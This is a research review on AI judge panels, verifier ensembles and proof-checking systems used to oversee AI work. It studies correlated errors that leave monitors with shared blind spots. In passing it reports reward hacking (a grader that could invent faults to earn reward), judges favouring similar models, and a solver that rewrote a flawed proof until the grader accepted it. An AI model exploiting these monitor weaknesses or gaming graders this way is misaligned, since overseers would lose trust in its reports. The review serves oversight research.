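The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. If 50 sessions all produced the same brilliant idea, each would score high on creativity, but the pool would get the lowest possible score for diversity. Hu and colleagues asked raters to judge originality relative to the other solutions, which should penalize repetition somewhat but doesn't measure how varied the pool is.

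Whether the narrowness of AI ideas matters depends on how much better the average AI idea is and how well someone can choose among the ideas. The table compares 100 different human ideas with 100 AI ideas of which only five are distinct, the 5% that Si and colleagues found. It assumes that quality is normally distributed with the same spread in both pools, and measures quality in standard deviations above the average human idea. The best of five draws is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above its pool's average, and the best of a hundred 2.51. The table uses the earlier formula for choosing with a noisy judge, with noise twice the spread in quality.

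| AI's lead in average quality | Judge | Chosen from the AI pool | Chosen from the human pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Perfect | 2.66 | 2.51 |
| 1.5 | Noisy | 2.02 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | Perfect | 1.66 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | Noisy | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The narrow pool is better when its lead is as large as the one Hu and colleagues found, even though 95% of it is repetition. When the lead is half a standard deviation, the varied pool is much better for someone who can recognise the best idea, but hardly better for someone who can't. Diversity and good verification therefore make each other more valuable, and an overseer with poor judges gains little from a more varied pool.

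The lead of 1.5 comes from ratings of short written ideas, and the follow-up by Si and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the lead would hold in practice. The table also covers only the single best idea. An overseer who wants a list of everything that could go wrong with a system needs many different ideas, and would miss most of the risks if the list kept repeating the same five.

### People who use AI

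Taking ideas from AI can improve each person's work while making the group's work less varied. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories. Some worked without help, while others could ask GPT-4 for one story idea or for up to five. Readers rated the stories by people who could request five ideas as about 8% more novel and 9% more useful, meaning worth developing and publishing, than stories written without help. The less creative writers gained the most. But stories written with access to AI were more similar to each other than those written without it.

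Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) found the same narrowing when they reanalysed experiments on ChatGPT and creativity. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among people who used ChatGPT, 94% of ideas overlapped with somebody else's, and nine people gave their toy the same name. People who worked without it all had different ideas.

Each of these writers and inventors had good reason to use AI because it improved their own work. People working alone don't notice the loss, which appears only when someone compares their results. Human reviewers who each consult the same model before deciding could lose their independence in the same way.

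### Ways to widen the pool

The easiest way to make pooled AI ideas more varied is to change the prompt. In a 2024 study, Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Terwiesch had GPT-4 suggest new products for students. They got the most variety by telling the model to list short ideas first, then revise them to be bolder and more different from each other. The resulting ideas were nearly as varied as those from a group of students.

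Schaeffer and colleagues had less success with a simpler approach, which was to reword the prompt. They tried five alternatives, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to work out what most models would write and then do something else. The best wordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant, and far more answers could not be classified. The first method may have worked better because a model revising a whole list has its earlier ideas in its input, unlike a model answering in separate runs, though no experiment compared the two methods directly.

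In experiments by Ueda and colleagues, the share of distinct ideas rose from 69% to 77% when the model criticized and revised its own ideas once, and to 86% after four rounds. Using several critics at once added less. According to a GPT-4 judge, the extra rounds barely improved the ideas. An overseer may still benefit from more distinct ideas of the same average quality.

Drafting alone before discussion worked very well for people, but there is less evidence that it helps AI agents. Chen and colleagues conclude that it preserves diversity, but their results are mixed. With GPT-5.1, drafting alone first scored 2.53, compared with 1.66 for their standard discussion and 2.82 for a discussion in which every agent saw everything from the start. With DeepSeek-V3 agents described as senior researchers, the fully open discussion again scored higher than drafting alone first, by 3.13 to 2.67, and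 it did so on all 20 topics.

This doesn't contradict the experiments on people, where nominal groups did well because the researchers kept everyone's ideas. The groups in Chen and colleagues' study merged their drafts into one proposal, which threw away most of the variety. *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming* (Straub, Khan and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the experiments on people. Two agents with different professions, such as a doctor and an engineer, posted ideas on a shared board that kept every idea. The agents worked separately, together, or separately first and then together, with 15 ideas each in every case. Straub and colleagues report that the arrangement affected the diversity of the ideas, but they tested only one question, about training medical staff, which is too little to recommend one arrangement over another.

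Mixing models is the most promising remedy for shared training. Jiang and colleagues warn that it may disappoint because different models gave such similar answers. However, the least similar pairs of models had an average similarity of 0.71, about the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. Chen and colleagues tested groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed groups' proposals scored 3.40, compared with 2.76 for groups of DeepSeek-V3 alone, and were more varied on 19 of 20 topics.

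A smaller test on five topics found no gain for the same kind of group, but it had only 25 proposals per topic to compare with 50, and smaller samples tend to score lower. The larger test therefore deserves more weight, although Chen and colleagues didn't run GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 alone in the same arrangement. One of them might produce more varied proposals than DeepSeek-V3 does alone, in which case some of the gain came from using a different model rather than from mixing models.

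## Experiments on panels of AI judges

Models from different companies presumably have different weaknesses, so a vote among several AI judges should cancel some of their mistakes. Several small models can also cost less to run than one large one. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Pat Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller models from different families did better than single large judges across six datasets.

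Kohli accepts this result but describes it as a comparison with the average individual judge. A panel beats its average member fairly easily, because voting reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but beating its best member is much harder.

### Nine judges and their best member

In May 2026, Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of these three datasets, all labelled by a hundred people, and treated the most common label for each item as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt, which is the closest of the four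 tasks to the work AI judges usually do.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Effective number of votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on MNLI, which is well within the noise, and trailed its best member by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the other three datasets. But the best judge varied, from Qwen3-32B on MNLI to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and an overseer needs labelled examples to identify it. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the vote beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average. That fits what Verga and colleagues found, and it makes a panel a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which judge is best.

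On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. An overseer who treats a unanimous verdict as nearly certain would therefore be badly overconfident.

Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' answers barely changed the effective number of votes, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Five judges supplied about 90% of what all nine did.

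### What independent votes would have achieved

Kohli estimated how accurate the majority would be if the judges voted independently. For each correct label, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each possible label, separately for items with low, moderate or high disagreement among people. A simulation then drew each judge's vote at random from that judge's record, regardless of the other votes, and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times per item. On MNLI, the simulated majority was right 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real majority.

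Sorting the items by human disagreement was meant to account for items that are hard for every judge. It explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten levels of disagreement instead of three. However, human disagreement only roughly indicates which items are hard for AI. A phrase might mislead every model but no people, and the simulation would treat those errors as independent. The 94% is best read as the accuracy of hypothetical judges with no shared blind spots, which a real panel can't reach just by using a better voting method.

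Kohli's figures for people are a more realistic standard. Ten labels drawn at random from the hundred were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. Those draws are independent, so the loss comes entirely from items on which people disagree. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the AI judges' drop from nine votes to two, but they still counted for only about half as many votes as a similar number of people.

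Some of the shared errors may not be errors. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge missed, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But the effective number of votes was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Why better weighting closed so little of the shortfall

Kohli tried three alternatives to counting each vote equally:

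- **Accuracy weighting** gives each judge a weight based on how often it was right on labelled examples.
- **The Dawid–Skene method**, from 1979, uses no labels. It estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among judges.
- **Correlation weighting** uses labelled examples to favor judges whose errors overlap least.

Dawid–Skene gave the best reliable result, raising accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. This closed 10.5% of the shortfall, so Kohli concludes that better weighting closes at most 11%. Correlation weighting closed 20.6% on RewardBench, but Kohli sets it aside as unstable because it reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

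Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent opinion from about two votes' worth of information. That seems too strong as an explanation of these results. Putting all the weight on the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it would have closed 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench.

Accuracy weighting, one of the methods Kohli tested, hardly changes anything when judges have similar accuracy. On MNLI the best judge was right 72% of the time and the worst 64%, so the best judge's vote counted only about 1.1 times as much as the worst judge's, which rarely changes the majority vote of nine judges. Dawid–Skene, another method Kohli tested, assumes independent errors, so it can overestimate the reliability of judges who make the same mistakes. This is probably why it did worse than a simple majority on MNLI, at 70.7%.

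Newer methods try to model the shared causes of judges' errors. Kohli cites one, CARE, that reduced errors in combined judgments by up to 25%, but Kohli did not test it on this panel. An overseer with enough labelled examples may do better by finding the strongest judge and relying on it alone.

### Thirty-two judges and the spread of opinion

Kohli's judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the test on the same three kinds of item with 32 judges, most of them newer, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Measured by right-or-wrong errors, the panel was worth 2.0 votes on MNLI, 2.2 on SNLI and 2.0 on AlphaNLI. These values are almost the same as Kohli's, even though the panel had newer models and more than three times as many judges.

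The count changes if the aim is to reproduce the spread of human opinion. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. An error count treats the second and third labels as equally wrong, although three times as many people chose the second. Li and colleagues instead compared each label's share of the panel's votes with its share among people, and added up the squared differences to get the squared distance.

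A random sample of people also misses the full split by some amount. With m people, the expected squared distance is J/m, where J is one minus the sum of the squared shares. In the example, J is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 0.54. If E is the panel's average squared distance and J is also averaged over items, then

equivalent number of people = J/E

By this measure, the panel was equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A second measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from human opinion are, gives 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 respectively.

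Part of the rise in these numbers comes from a change of unit, because they count people and the earlier figures count independent votes. Greater variety also added little accuracy on AlphaNLI, where more varied panels matched human opinion only slightly better than less varied ones of the same size. And the number doesn't always rise. On 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a slightly different panel of 32 was worth 1.7 votes on right-or-wrong errors but only 1.5 people at matching the split.

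Adding more judges would not help much with either aim. If the added judges resembled the existing ones, a panel of unlimited size would match human opinion about as well as 2.4 people on MNLI, 4.0 on SNLI and 3.7 on AlphaNLI.

### Replacing redundant judges

Li and colleagues compared every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 judges, over 3.5 million panels for each of the four datasets. For both sizes and on every dataset, at least one panel was both more accurate and more varied than the obvious choice, the panel made up of the most accurate judges.

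Replacing one or two members of a panel raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points when the researchers chose the replacements to maximize accuracy. When they chose replacements to maximize variety without losing accuracy, accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and their measure of variety rose by 25% to 56%. In the second case, they removed judges ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy and added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd.

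Replacing a strong judge with a weaker one can improve a panel if the weaker judge makes different mistakes. Three strong judges with the same blind spot are a majority on a panel of five, so they decide the result whenever that blind spot matters. If one of them is replaced, the other three judges can then outvote the remaining two. Similarly, Kohli found that removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, raised a panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points.

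The size of these gains is uncertain because Li and colleagues tested the new panels on the same items they had used to choose them. There are 3,645 ways to replace one or two members of a panel of five and 6,475 ways for a panel of seven. The best of so many panels would look better than the original partly by luck, especially when the gain is only about one point on 1,000 items. An overseer should choose the panel on one set of labelled items and test it on another.

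### Why models make the same mistakes

Using judges from different companies doesn't eliminate correlated errors. Among Kohli's judges, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined judges from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while pairs from the same company averaged 0.44.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked among the three wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by random choice.

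Random picking is a low standard for comparison, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Comparing how often different pairs of models match is more informative. On the Hugging Face data, pairs from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also matched more often. On HELM, the researchers' regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, and 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

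Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probability each gives to every option. Expected agreement is what that chance would be if the models were independent but had the same accuracies. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree 81.3% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 90% of the time, their CAPA score is 0.46. The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical, fully confident ones.

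Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure, but the two results are not fully independent because both groups used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

Neither study establishes why this happens. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of it. Mistakes in the answer keys could make the trend look worse than it is, because accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer to those questions and all be marked wrong.

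Similarity also affects how judges mark answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark, without an answer key, the answers 39 models gave to 8,707 questions. Even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet Llama was the better model, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. If all the judges on a panel resemble the generator, voting won't remove this bias.

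Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models, and found that this method overrated less accurate models and underrated more accurate ones. Underrating is more worrying for oversight, because the model being checked may be more capable than its judge.

A legal benchmark shows how shared mistakes limit the benefit of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models answered questions rather than judging answers, but a vote works the same way. The most common answer was right 84.3% of the time, about ten points better than the average model but worse than four of the 15, including the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

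At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would be expected to reach 98.7%. The figure is therefore no evidence that the models collectively knew the answers, which is how Manrique and colleagues interpret it. Some of the shared mistakes were also due to flawed questions. Two of the ten hardest questions depended on a document that the models had not received, and another had a self-contradictory answer option.

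### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report much better results with Weaver, their weighted ensemble. It combines the scores of their 33 verifiers to pick one of 100 answers by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Learning good weights directly takes many labelled answers, but Weaver estimates them mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

It first turns every score into an acceptance or a rejection, and drops verifiers whose overall acceptance rate is implausible, such as those that accept nearly everything when few answers are correct. Then it counts how often each pair of verifiers accepts the same answer. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, and let tᵢ and fᵢ be the rates at which verifier i accepts correct and wrong ones. If the errors of verifiers i and j are independent once the correctness of the answer is fixed, then

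P(both accept) = p × tᵢ × tⱼ + (1 − p) × fᵢ × fⱼ

P(i accepts) = p × tᵢ + (1 − p) × fᵢ

Weaver can measure the left-hand sides without labels. All 33 verifiers would give 528 pairs but only 66 unknown rates, so it searches for the rates that best fit all the equations together. It still needs a small labelled sample, about 1% of the questions, to estimate p and set the acceptance thresholds.

A short calculation shows why agreement is informative. The two equations imply that a pair of verifiers accepts the same answer more often than unrelated verifiers would, by

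p(1 − p) × (tᵢ − fᵢ) × (tⱼ − fⱼ)

Suppose half the answers are correct, and two verifiers each accept 90% of correct answers (t) and 30% of wrong ones (f). Both accept the same answer 45% of the time. Each accepts 60% of all answers, so the figure would be 36% if their verdicts were unrelated. A verifier that guesses has t equal to f, so its acceptances coincide with another verifier's no more often than unrelated verdicts would. Once Weaver has estimated the rates, it multiplies an answer's odds of being correct by t/f for every acceptance and by (1 − t)/(1 − f) for every rejection. It then submits the answer with the highest odds.

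If the assumption of independent errors is false, Weaver would overestimate the skill of verifiers that make the same mistakes, because they agree more often than unrelated ones. It would then count their verdicts as separate pieces of evidence.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between the verifiers' scores and present this as evidence of diversity. But good verifiers' scores should be correlated, because they all depend on whether the answer is correct. In the example, the two verifiers' verdicts have a correlation of 0.38 even though their errors are independent. A value close to zero may therefore mean that many of the 33 verifiers were poor. The 0.03 figure also isn't comparable with Kohli's 0.39, which measures the correlation of errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues themselves say that adding verifiers brought diminishing returns partly because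 the verifiers shared biases on hard questions.

The method nevertheless worked well. The table gives averages over four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| How the system chose among 100 answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common final answer | 72.2% |
| Single top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
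| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver's lead of 18.6 points over plain averaging overstates the benefit of weighting, because Weaver could draw on all 33 verifiers and plain averaging on only ten. When both methods used the same verifiers, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points.

Much of the improvement came from dropping bad verifiers. In one comparison, this step raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. On GPQA Diamond, it raised accuracy from 52.0% to 72.7%. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the correct answers to identify the best few verifiers, averaging those beat choosing the most common answer by 15.0 points. Weaver, which used hardly any labels, did about as well, with a lead of 15.5 points.

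### Why Weaver gains where Kohli's panel does not

The algorithm is probably not the main reason, because Dawid–Skene also estimates accuracy from agreement and assumes independent errors, and it barely helped Kohli's panel.

Kohli's panel had to give a verdict on every item, so it got an item wrong whenever most of its judges were misled, whereas Weaver only has to rank one correct answer above all the wrong ones. If 40 of the 100 answers are correct, the verifiers can underrate 39 of them and still succeed. Weaver's questions also have definite answers, while people often disagreed about the labels in Kohli's main datasets. An overseer with one solution and a hundred verdicts on it is closer to Kohli's situation and should expect less from pooling than Weaver's results suggest.

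The mix of verifiers matters too. Kohli's judges were general-purpose models that all received the same prompt and had similar accuracy on MNLI. Weaver's verifiers varied far more in quality, so Weaver had more to gain from ignoring the bad ones. Their training also differed. Some reward models score a whole response, for instance, while others check each step of the reasoning, which may lead them to make different mistakes.

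Finally, the two studies use different baselines. Kohli compares the panel with its best member and with hypothetical independent judges. Weaver's largest gains are over the first answer, a plain average and the most common answer, which uses no verifier. In Weaver, combining several verifiers improved accuracy by at most 8.5 points over the best single verifier. That is much less than its largest gains, but Kohli's panel did not beat its best member by more than the margin of noise on any dataset.

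## Experiments in which one objection is enough to reject

A panel vote counts the judges' verdicts and ignores their reasons, which wastes information when a judge can say exactly where the work goes wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes an Olympiad solution in which an early step showed that a set of numbers could not contain both d and −d. A later step assumed that all the nonzero numbers in the set therefore had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second, so the proof has a hole even if nine other reviewers approved it. Anyone who sees the two passages side by side can confirm this in a minute.

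An approval is much harder to check than an objection, because the reviewer may have verified every step or overlooked the bad one. Reading a flawed proof repeatedly is therefore like repeatedly attempting a problem with a right answer, where one success is enough. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw on each reading, nine independent readings give a 96% chance of noticing it at least once, but only a 10% chance of noticing it in a majority of the readings.

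### Checking a proof in smaller and smaller parts

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of using the any-objection rule. The simplest has a model check the whole proof several times and rejects it if any check finds a serious error. Another splits the proof into pieces of a few lines and runs one check on each. Each checker receives the whole proof for context but is told to look for errors only in its own piece.

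The progressive version combines these two. It checks the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter, and drops the proof after any round in which a check finds an error. An obviously bad proof therefore needs only one check, while a proof that passes is read more closely in the next round. With three rounds, a proof gets at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

The main test used 300 human-graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems. A single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct proofs and about 32% of the flawed ones (calculated from the reported scores). Three progressive rounds accepted 86% of the correct proofs and 16% of the flawed ones. Majority voting on the same proofs made almost no difference, regardless of the number of votes. A model that usually overlooks an error will overlook it in most of the votes. The voting test was preliminary, and Huang and colleagues left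 majority voting out of their later comparisons.

The table also includes Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a checker can't score well by accepting or rejecting everything.

| | One check | Twelve checks of the whole proof | Three progressive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, balanced score | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
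| GPT-5-mini, cost per proof | $0.006 | $0.071 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, balanced score | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, cost per proof | $0.001 | $0.018 | $0.005 |

Progressive checking did about as well as twelve full readings for between a fifth and a third of the price. It also improved results for most of the models tested on two other datasets, one of 200 recent competition solutions and one of university-level problems. GPT-5 labeled the university problems, so those results partly measure agreement with GPT-5.

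Better checking also led to better proofs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when it answered directly. It scored 17 when it revised its proofs until they passed twelve full checks, and 22 with progressive checking. Progressive checking used nearly eight times as many tokens as answering directly. Six problems are too few to tell how large the difference between the two checking methods is.

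### Systems built around objections

A system that acts on every objection needs protection against invented ones. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs, but the model could earn its full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and making up the faults. They therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score.

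This let the researchers label new proofs without human graders. The grader analysed each proof many times, and whenever it reported a fault, several meta-verifications voted on whether that fault was real, rather than on the whole proof. A proof got a low label only if enough analyses with confirmed faults supported that label, and it counted as correct only if no analysis found a confirmed fault. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

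For each of the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It kept the proofs with the best average scores and rewrote them in response to the checks, favoring checks that reported faults. It stopped after 16 rounds or as soon as a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how much it helped to require that a proof pass all 64 checks.

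*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), a Google system in which many AI agents work on one research problem, applies the any-objection rule to finished proofs. Several agents review the whole argument, and the system merges duplicate criticisms but keeps every distinct one. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, even if other agents say in general terms that it looks right. Because each defect comes with a location, the system can repair one section instead of starting again.

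The same researchers used a vote for a different decision. They had two proofs of each of 300 theorems, one from a run with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one from a run with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The system critiqued the first proof eight times and submitted it if the verdict was "correct" at least five times. Otherwise it submitted the second. According to an automated grader, the two runs were right 54% and 55% of the time, and this rule reached 71%, not far below the 77% that perfect selection would have achieved. A vote makes sense here because one doubtful objection isn't a good enough reason to switch to a proof that the system hasn't critiqued and that is often wrong.

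### What extra readings cost

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured the downside of extra readings on short Python programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs and could see some of the tests. Dong called a program defective if it passed those tests but failed a larger hidden set, and correct if it passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra, an auditor from another company, then read each program eight times without seeing the hidden tests.

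The auditor caught 10.7% of the 110 defective programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight readings combined. It also flagged more of the correct programs, up from about 4.5% to 16.0%. If all defects had been equally easy to notice, it would have caught about 60% of them in eight independent readings. The gain was smaller because, as with coverage, the auditor mostly found the same easy cases in later readings, and the eighth reading added only 1.9 percentage points.

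Even at a rate of 16%, false alarms would outnumber the defects caught, because Haiku had written 910 correct programs and only 110 defective ones. At the measured rates, reading each program eight times would flag 33 defective programs and about 146 correct ones, so about four in five flagged programs would be correct. Among the unflagged programs, 91% would be correct, compared with 89% of all programs before the audit. These defects were unusually difficult to find, since the visible tests had already removed the easy ones, but an overseer who has run the obvious tests is left with the same kind of defects.

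Adding different models raised both rates. Twenty readings from three models caught 48.2% of the defects and flagged 36.0% of the correct programs. Changing the instructions may work better. When Dong added one sentence telling the original auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover, eight readings caught 60.9% of the defects and flagged 36.7% of the correct programs.

### Why most defects stayed unfound

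Of the 110 defective programs, 57 went unflagged in all twenty readings. Two AI raters judged that, for 44 of these, the task description did not specify what the program should do in the case where it failed the hidden tests. An auditor can only guess what such a test requires, and another reading adds no information about the requirement.

Dong tested this explanation by adding a rule to the task description for 32 of the unclear cases. The auditor had correctly diagnosed none of them before. It now diagnosed all nine programs whose added rule was consistent with the hidden tests and none of the 23 whose rule contradicted them. But those nine came from only five problems, and the result was not statistically significant. The raters' labels are also uncertain, since one rater was the AI agent that ran the study, and a third rater using different criteria counted 38 unclear cases instead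 of 44.

Missing information can't explain all the unflagged defects. Reading the programs 40 times with a wider range of auditors cut their number from 57 to 32, so some had only been hard to notice. If each reading has a 5% chance of catching a defect, twenty readings will all miss it 36% of the time.

Longer work is similarly difficult to check. Barkallah and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini look for errors in 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected them. After eight runs it still missed about 40% of the known errors. GPT-5.5 checked proofs of research problems that mathematicians had refereed, and rewriting the proofs seemed to help it more than rereading them. Extra readings barely helped when it read each proof as a whole. When it first rewrote the proof as separate blocks, each stating its own assumptions and conclusion, one reading caught 66% of the errors the referees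 had found, and further readings raised this to 71%.

### Who sorts the false alarms

An objection to work labelled correct may still be right. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that human graders had accepted but progressive checking had rejected. They judged that, of 20 objections by GPT-5, nine identified critical errors the graders had missed, nine were minor and two made no sense. Of 20 by the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 made no sense. The researchers were assessing their own method, but the difference between the models is large.

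Dong found much less support for the objections to correct programs. In a fresh set of readings, the auditor flagged 20 of the 150. Where an objection gave a usable input, Dong ran the program on it and compared the result with that of a reference solution. Two programs gave a different result from the reference and nine gave the same result. The other nine objections gave no usable input.

In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to review each proof eight times against a reference solution, and rejected any proof that drew an objection. Experts then graded 600 of the proofs and accepted 68% of those that exactly one review had objected to.

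By an estimate based on their figures, requiring two objections instead of one would cut the share of good proofs rejected from about 21% to 10%, but raise the share of accepted proofs that the experts would not accept from 8.7% to about 12%. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a panel of 14 AI judges did best when four objections were enough to reject. With that rule, the largest error across six models whose outputs people had labelled was 2.8%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote.

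Another option is to have a model or a person check the objections before anyone acts on them. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses its meta-verifier for this, and Barkallah and colleagues give a model the full list of objections and a description of how strict to be. In *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results in economic theory, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them, and Koren checked the objections personally. The refutation attempts exposed three false claims in one worked example. Checking by hand keeps a person in charge but takes too long when each piece of work draws several objections.

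Better instructions can reduce false objections. In Dong's experiments on scientific code, the auditor at first flagged 69% of the correct programs, sometimes because a program meant to carry out one step did not solve the whole problem. Clarifying that the program only had to carry out its step cut this to 36%, but the share of defective programs caught also fell, from 88% to 73%. Prompts designed to find errors can have the opposite effect. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that verifiers given such prompts rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, so the prompts needed a second round of tuning.

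A system also has to distinguish an objection from a missing answer. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) studied a system that accepted a proof only if three models approved it. In 10 of 12 verification attempts, one model returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the system counted as a rejection. No proof could have passed in those attempts, and nothing alerted the operators. But the strict rule was useful when one model approved three false solutions to an open problem and another model rejected them.

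### What surviving many checks is worth

When work passes a set of checks, the odds that it is correct are multiplied by the share of correct work the checks accept divided by the share of incorrect work they accept. The table gives this factor for three of the experiments. Some of the rates are calculated from other reported figures.

| Work and checks | Correct work accepted | Flawed work accepted | Odds multiplied by |
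|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs, one check | 92% | 32% | 2.8 |
| Olympiad proofs, three progressive rounds | 86% | 16% | 5.4 |
| Textbook proofs, eight reviews with a reference solution | about 80% | 7% | about 11 |
| Short programs, one reading | 96% | 89% | 1.1 |
| Short programs, eight readings | 84% | 70% | 1.2 |

Eight clean reviews were strong evidence that a textbook proof was correct, although experts still found substantive errors in 7.5% of the proofs that passed. For a short program, eight clean reviews were almost no evidence of correctness. An overseer who hears only that work "passed eight reviews" therefore learns very little. The reviewers of the textbook proofs had a correct solution to consult, which overseers of new research won't have.

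Checks are worth least when the checkers tend to miss the same errors. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that a model checking its own proofs in a separate session often missed their subtle flaws. Revision can make this worse by removing only the faults that the grader can detect. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a deeply flawed proof that a grader accepted almost completely after the solver rewrote it to address the grader's criticisms. DeepSeekMath-V2 also used one model to write, revise and check, so the experts' grades are much better evidence for its proofs than the 64 clean checks.

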